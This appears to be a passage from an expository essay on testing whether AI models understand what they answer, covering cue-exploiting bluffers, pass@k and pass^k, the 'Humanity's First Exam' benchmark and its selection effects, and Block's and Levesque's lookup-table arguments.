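The ratio of 376,000 holds only if the bluffer has no cues to the answers. Suppose the changed words contain cues, and a bluffer who follows them gets 80% of the items right. If the mistakes are independent, the ratio for ten passed pairs falls to (0.95 / 0.8)²⁰, or about 31.

Mistakes in the two halves of a pair often occur together, which weakens the evidence further. In the pair about the well, for example, the answer is "yes" for the better-sounding method, so this one cue gives both answers. Suppose a bluffer's cues give the right answer to both halves in 80% of pairs and the wrong answer to both in the rest. The bluffer still gets 80% of items right but passes 80% of pairs instead of 64%, and ten passed pairs give a ratio of only (0.9025 / 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.3.

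The problem is worst when the writer repeats the same cue in every pair. If one bluffer in ten has noticed that good-sounding methods go with "yes", that bluffer will pass all ten pairs. Someone who understands will pass all ten about 36% of the time, so the ratio is roughly 0.36 / 0.1 = 3.6. Adding more pairs with the same flaw lowers the ratio, because someone who understands has more chances to make a mistake, while the bluffer who noticed the cue still passes every pair.

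An examiner can sometimes measure a bluffer's success rate instead of assuming it. GPT-5.6, for example, got 51.5% of the Ukrainian judges' questions right from the options alone. If someone who understands the material gets 95%, a right answer from GPT-5.6 has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.515 = 1.8 in favor of understanding. If the examiner had assumed random guessing among the four options, the ratio would have been 3.8.

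### Right once and right every time

A tester can also give a model the same question several times, since many models answer differently each time. Two measures summarise the results. *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and *pass^k* is the probability of success in all k. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

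A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 66%. Pass@4 suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, while pass^4 suits tasks where nobody checks the attempts.

If the errors are not independent, pass^k can be much higher. A second model might also get 90% of answers right, but always fail the same tenth of the questions. Its pass^4 would be 90%, because it always answers the rest correctly.

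### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a large test of this kind on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure a model's "ceiling", the hardest thing it can do, and hide its "floor", the easy things it sometimes gets wrong. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

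The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a *seed* question and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only. DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

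To find seeds, Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts about silly mistakes by new models. They assembled a pilot set of 500 questions from these and other sources and sorted the questions into 23 basic skills. They then wrote new questions, each of which had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, and be solvable without special knowledge. At least one of five models had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. This produced 321 seeds, though the finished exam has only 136 families and covers 20 of the skills.

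Eighteen models then took the exam. The top five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Family pass^4 is a stricter measure. As Faisal explains it, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 right answers in all. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

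The fall from about 97% to 86% is much smaller than independent errors would have caused. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The figure is 52% for a model that is right 96% of the time and 72% for one that is right 98% of the time. Astra got 97.8% on single tries, which predicts 70%, but its actual score was over 22 points higher.

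Astra did better than this because its errors were concentrated in a few families. It averaged 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 wrong answers per family. Only 7.6% of families failed, so a failed family had an average of about 0.35 / 0.076 = 4.6 wrong answers out of 16. If the errors had been independent, that average would have been about 1.2. Concentrated errors are better for users than random ones, because users can learn which kinds of question to avoid.

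How errors are distributed also matters for tasks with many steps. Rojas warns that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can fail most such tasks if small errors compound. At 97%, a model would fail a task with 23 independent steps slightly more than half the time. But if the errors are concentrated, as they are here, the model may complete many long tasks and nearly always fail the ones that involve something it is bad at, such as tracing a path through a picture.

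The top five models got 100% on the looser measure, family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one right answer out of 16 is enough, a model that was right only a quarter of the time would pass 99% of families, assuming independent answers. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap, and it ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Since family pass@4 is close to 100% for every model, the gap adds little information to the stricter score. One success also doesn't show that a model has a skill but uses it unreliably.

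Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Answers within a family tend to be right or wrong together, so the exam's statistical precision is closer to that of 136 independent questions than 544. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by treating each family as a unit when they calculate uncertainty. By a rough calculation, Astra's 92.4% could be off by four or five points in either direction.

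### Choosing questions that models had failed

The scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in a way that left out every question the five models never got wrong. Leaving those questions out is sensible in a test meant to find weaknesses, but it makes the models look less reliable than they are.

The selection also let in some questions that aren't especially hard. Five models with four attempts each make 20 attempts per question. If every model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%. Such a question could be selected because of one chance error, and would look easier when tested again. The three variations didn't have to meet this condition, so comparing a model's scores on seeds and variations would help show how much the selection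 affects scores.

The choice of the five models might also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so questions that exploit a weakness peculiar to OpenAI's models had fewer chances to be selected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the two best scores on single tries. They may be the most reliable models, but the selection could also have helped them if new models share weaknesses with their predecessors. The effect would be small if models from different companies fail the same questions, as Studdiford and Lupyan found in their study of everyday reasoning, where even odd-looking mistakes on particular questions were consistent across models.

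Human raters also made mistakes on the exam. At least three of the four got each seed right, and Faisal gives their average as 90.8%. If errors were independent, a person with that average would pass only 21% of families. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because people's errors cluster too, but the published average is for single attempts and isn't enough to calculate it. A comparison with the models therefore needs people to answer whole families several times.

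### Careless or confused?

A model that gets a question right on three attempts and wrong on the fourth may have understood the question and made a slip, or it may have been guessing with the help of a good cue. The family score is the same in both cases, but the pattern of errors can help separate them. The two imaginary models below each get 12 of 16 answers right in a family about counting blocks.

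| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Second model | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Both models fail the family. The first has a specific problem with the fourth question. If some of the blocks there are partly hidden, it may be counting only the ones that are fully visible. The second seems to count correctly most of the time, with occasional slips. Reading the wrong answers also helps, because a model that misunderstands a question will tend to give the same wrong answer every time, while slips should vary more.

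Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. A model that miscounts mugs probably has the concepts of a mug and of counting, so most of these failures are poor evidence of missing concepts. Longer reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. This fits the idea that many of the text errors were slips, because extra time lets a model check its work but gives it no new information.

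Consistency can also change for reasons unrelated to understanding. Most language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose each token. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that when models graded the same essays repeatedly, a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between gradings, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, one model gave exactly the same grades every time. Its pass@k and pass^k would be equal, but the grades could still be wrong. On three of four essay collections, even the most accurate model was further from the human scores than two trained human raters were from each other.

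Testers should therefore report the temperature along with pass^k, and give more weight to success across variations of a question than to repeated success on one question. A model can repeat a memorised answer or a lucky guess when the question stays the same, but it has to account for what has changed to get the variations right.

People's mistakes aren't all carelessness either. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, people tended to repeat their errors, and their accuracy the first time correlated with their accuracy the second time at 0.60. A tester who sees an error only once can't tell whether it was careless, so it is also worth asking people twice.

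### A machine that looks up every reply

All these calculations assume that a bluffer gets some questions wrong. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that gets none wrong, to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep only those in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, a machine searches the stored conversations for one that begins with the exchange so far, and types its next line. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing Test, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

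He also describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

No number of right answers can be evidence against Block's machine. If someone who understands is right 95% of the time and the machine is right every time, each right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which slightly favours the machine. An examiner can dismiss the machine only by showing that it was never a realistic possibility.

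Block considers the objection that a list of every sensible hour-long conversation would be impossibly long. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. If we can coherently imagine a machine that responds sensibly without being intelligent, then intelligence can't just mean responding sensibly.

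Hector Levesque, who later helped devise the Winograd schemas, thought that the size of the list mattered a great deal. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, was mainly answering the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a book of instructions so well that his written replies seem to come from a native speaker. Levesque replaced Chinese with addition, which is easier to analyse. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must write down the totals.

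One way to do this is to look up the answer in a book. The book would have ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each with ten billion sections for the second number, and so on through all twenty. Anyone using it would get every total right without adding anything. But it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰, which makes his point stronger. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) estimated how much information anyone could physically store, and according to Levesque, even those generous estimates fall well short of 10²⁰⁰.

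Levesque thought the largest book anyone could build would contain about 10²⁰ of the totals. The chance that it covered a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

A different book, short enough to fit in a pamphlet, has a table of sums for single digits and instructions for adding each column from right to left, with carrying. Someone who memorised this book would get every total right, and Levesque says they would have learned to add, even if they had never heard the word "addition". They could also add a longer list of numbers with almost no change to the method, whereas the first book could not handle a longer list. He concludes that any practical way of getting these totals right without outside help has to take the numbers apart and combine the results, and that we would call this adding.

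Block and Levesque can both be right. Block shows that correct behaviour doesn't logically guarantee understanding, while an examiner only needs to know whether any real test-taker could succeed by looking up the answers. No real test-taker could look up the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque admits that a table of 10²⁰ entries might just be possible for adding two such numbers, but he wouldn't say that someone who used it could add.

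Most tests are far smaller than that. All 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam, with their answers, would fit easily on a phone, so the test relies on keeping most of its questions private to prevent lookup. To get the protection Levesque describes, a tester has to draw new questions at random from a range too large for anyone to store, for example by using templates with many possible numbers.

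Even then, a bluffer may not need a table. Block suggests that a more practical machine could combine some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, since it would only have to do as well as people, who misread things and get bored. A large range of questions doesn't rule out tricks. If the person in the Summation Room only had to say whether each total was odd or even, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, but the person could answer by looking only at the last digit of each number.
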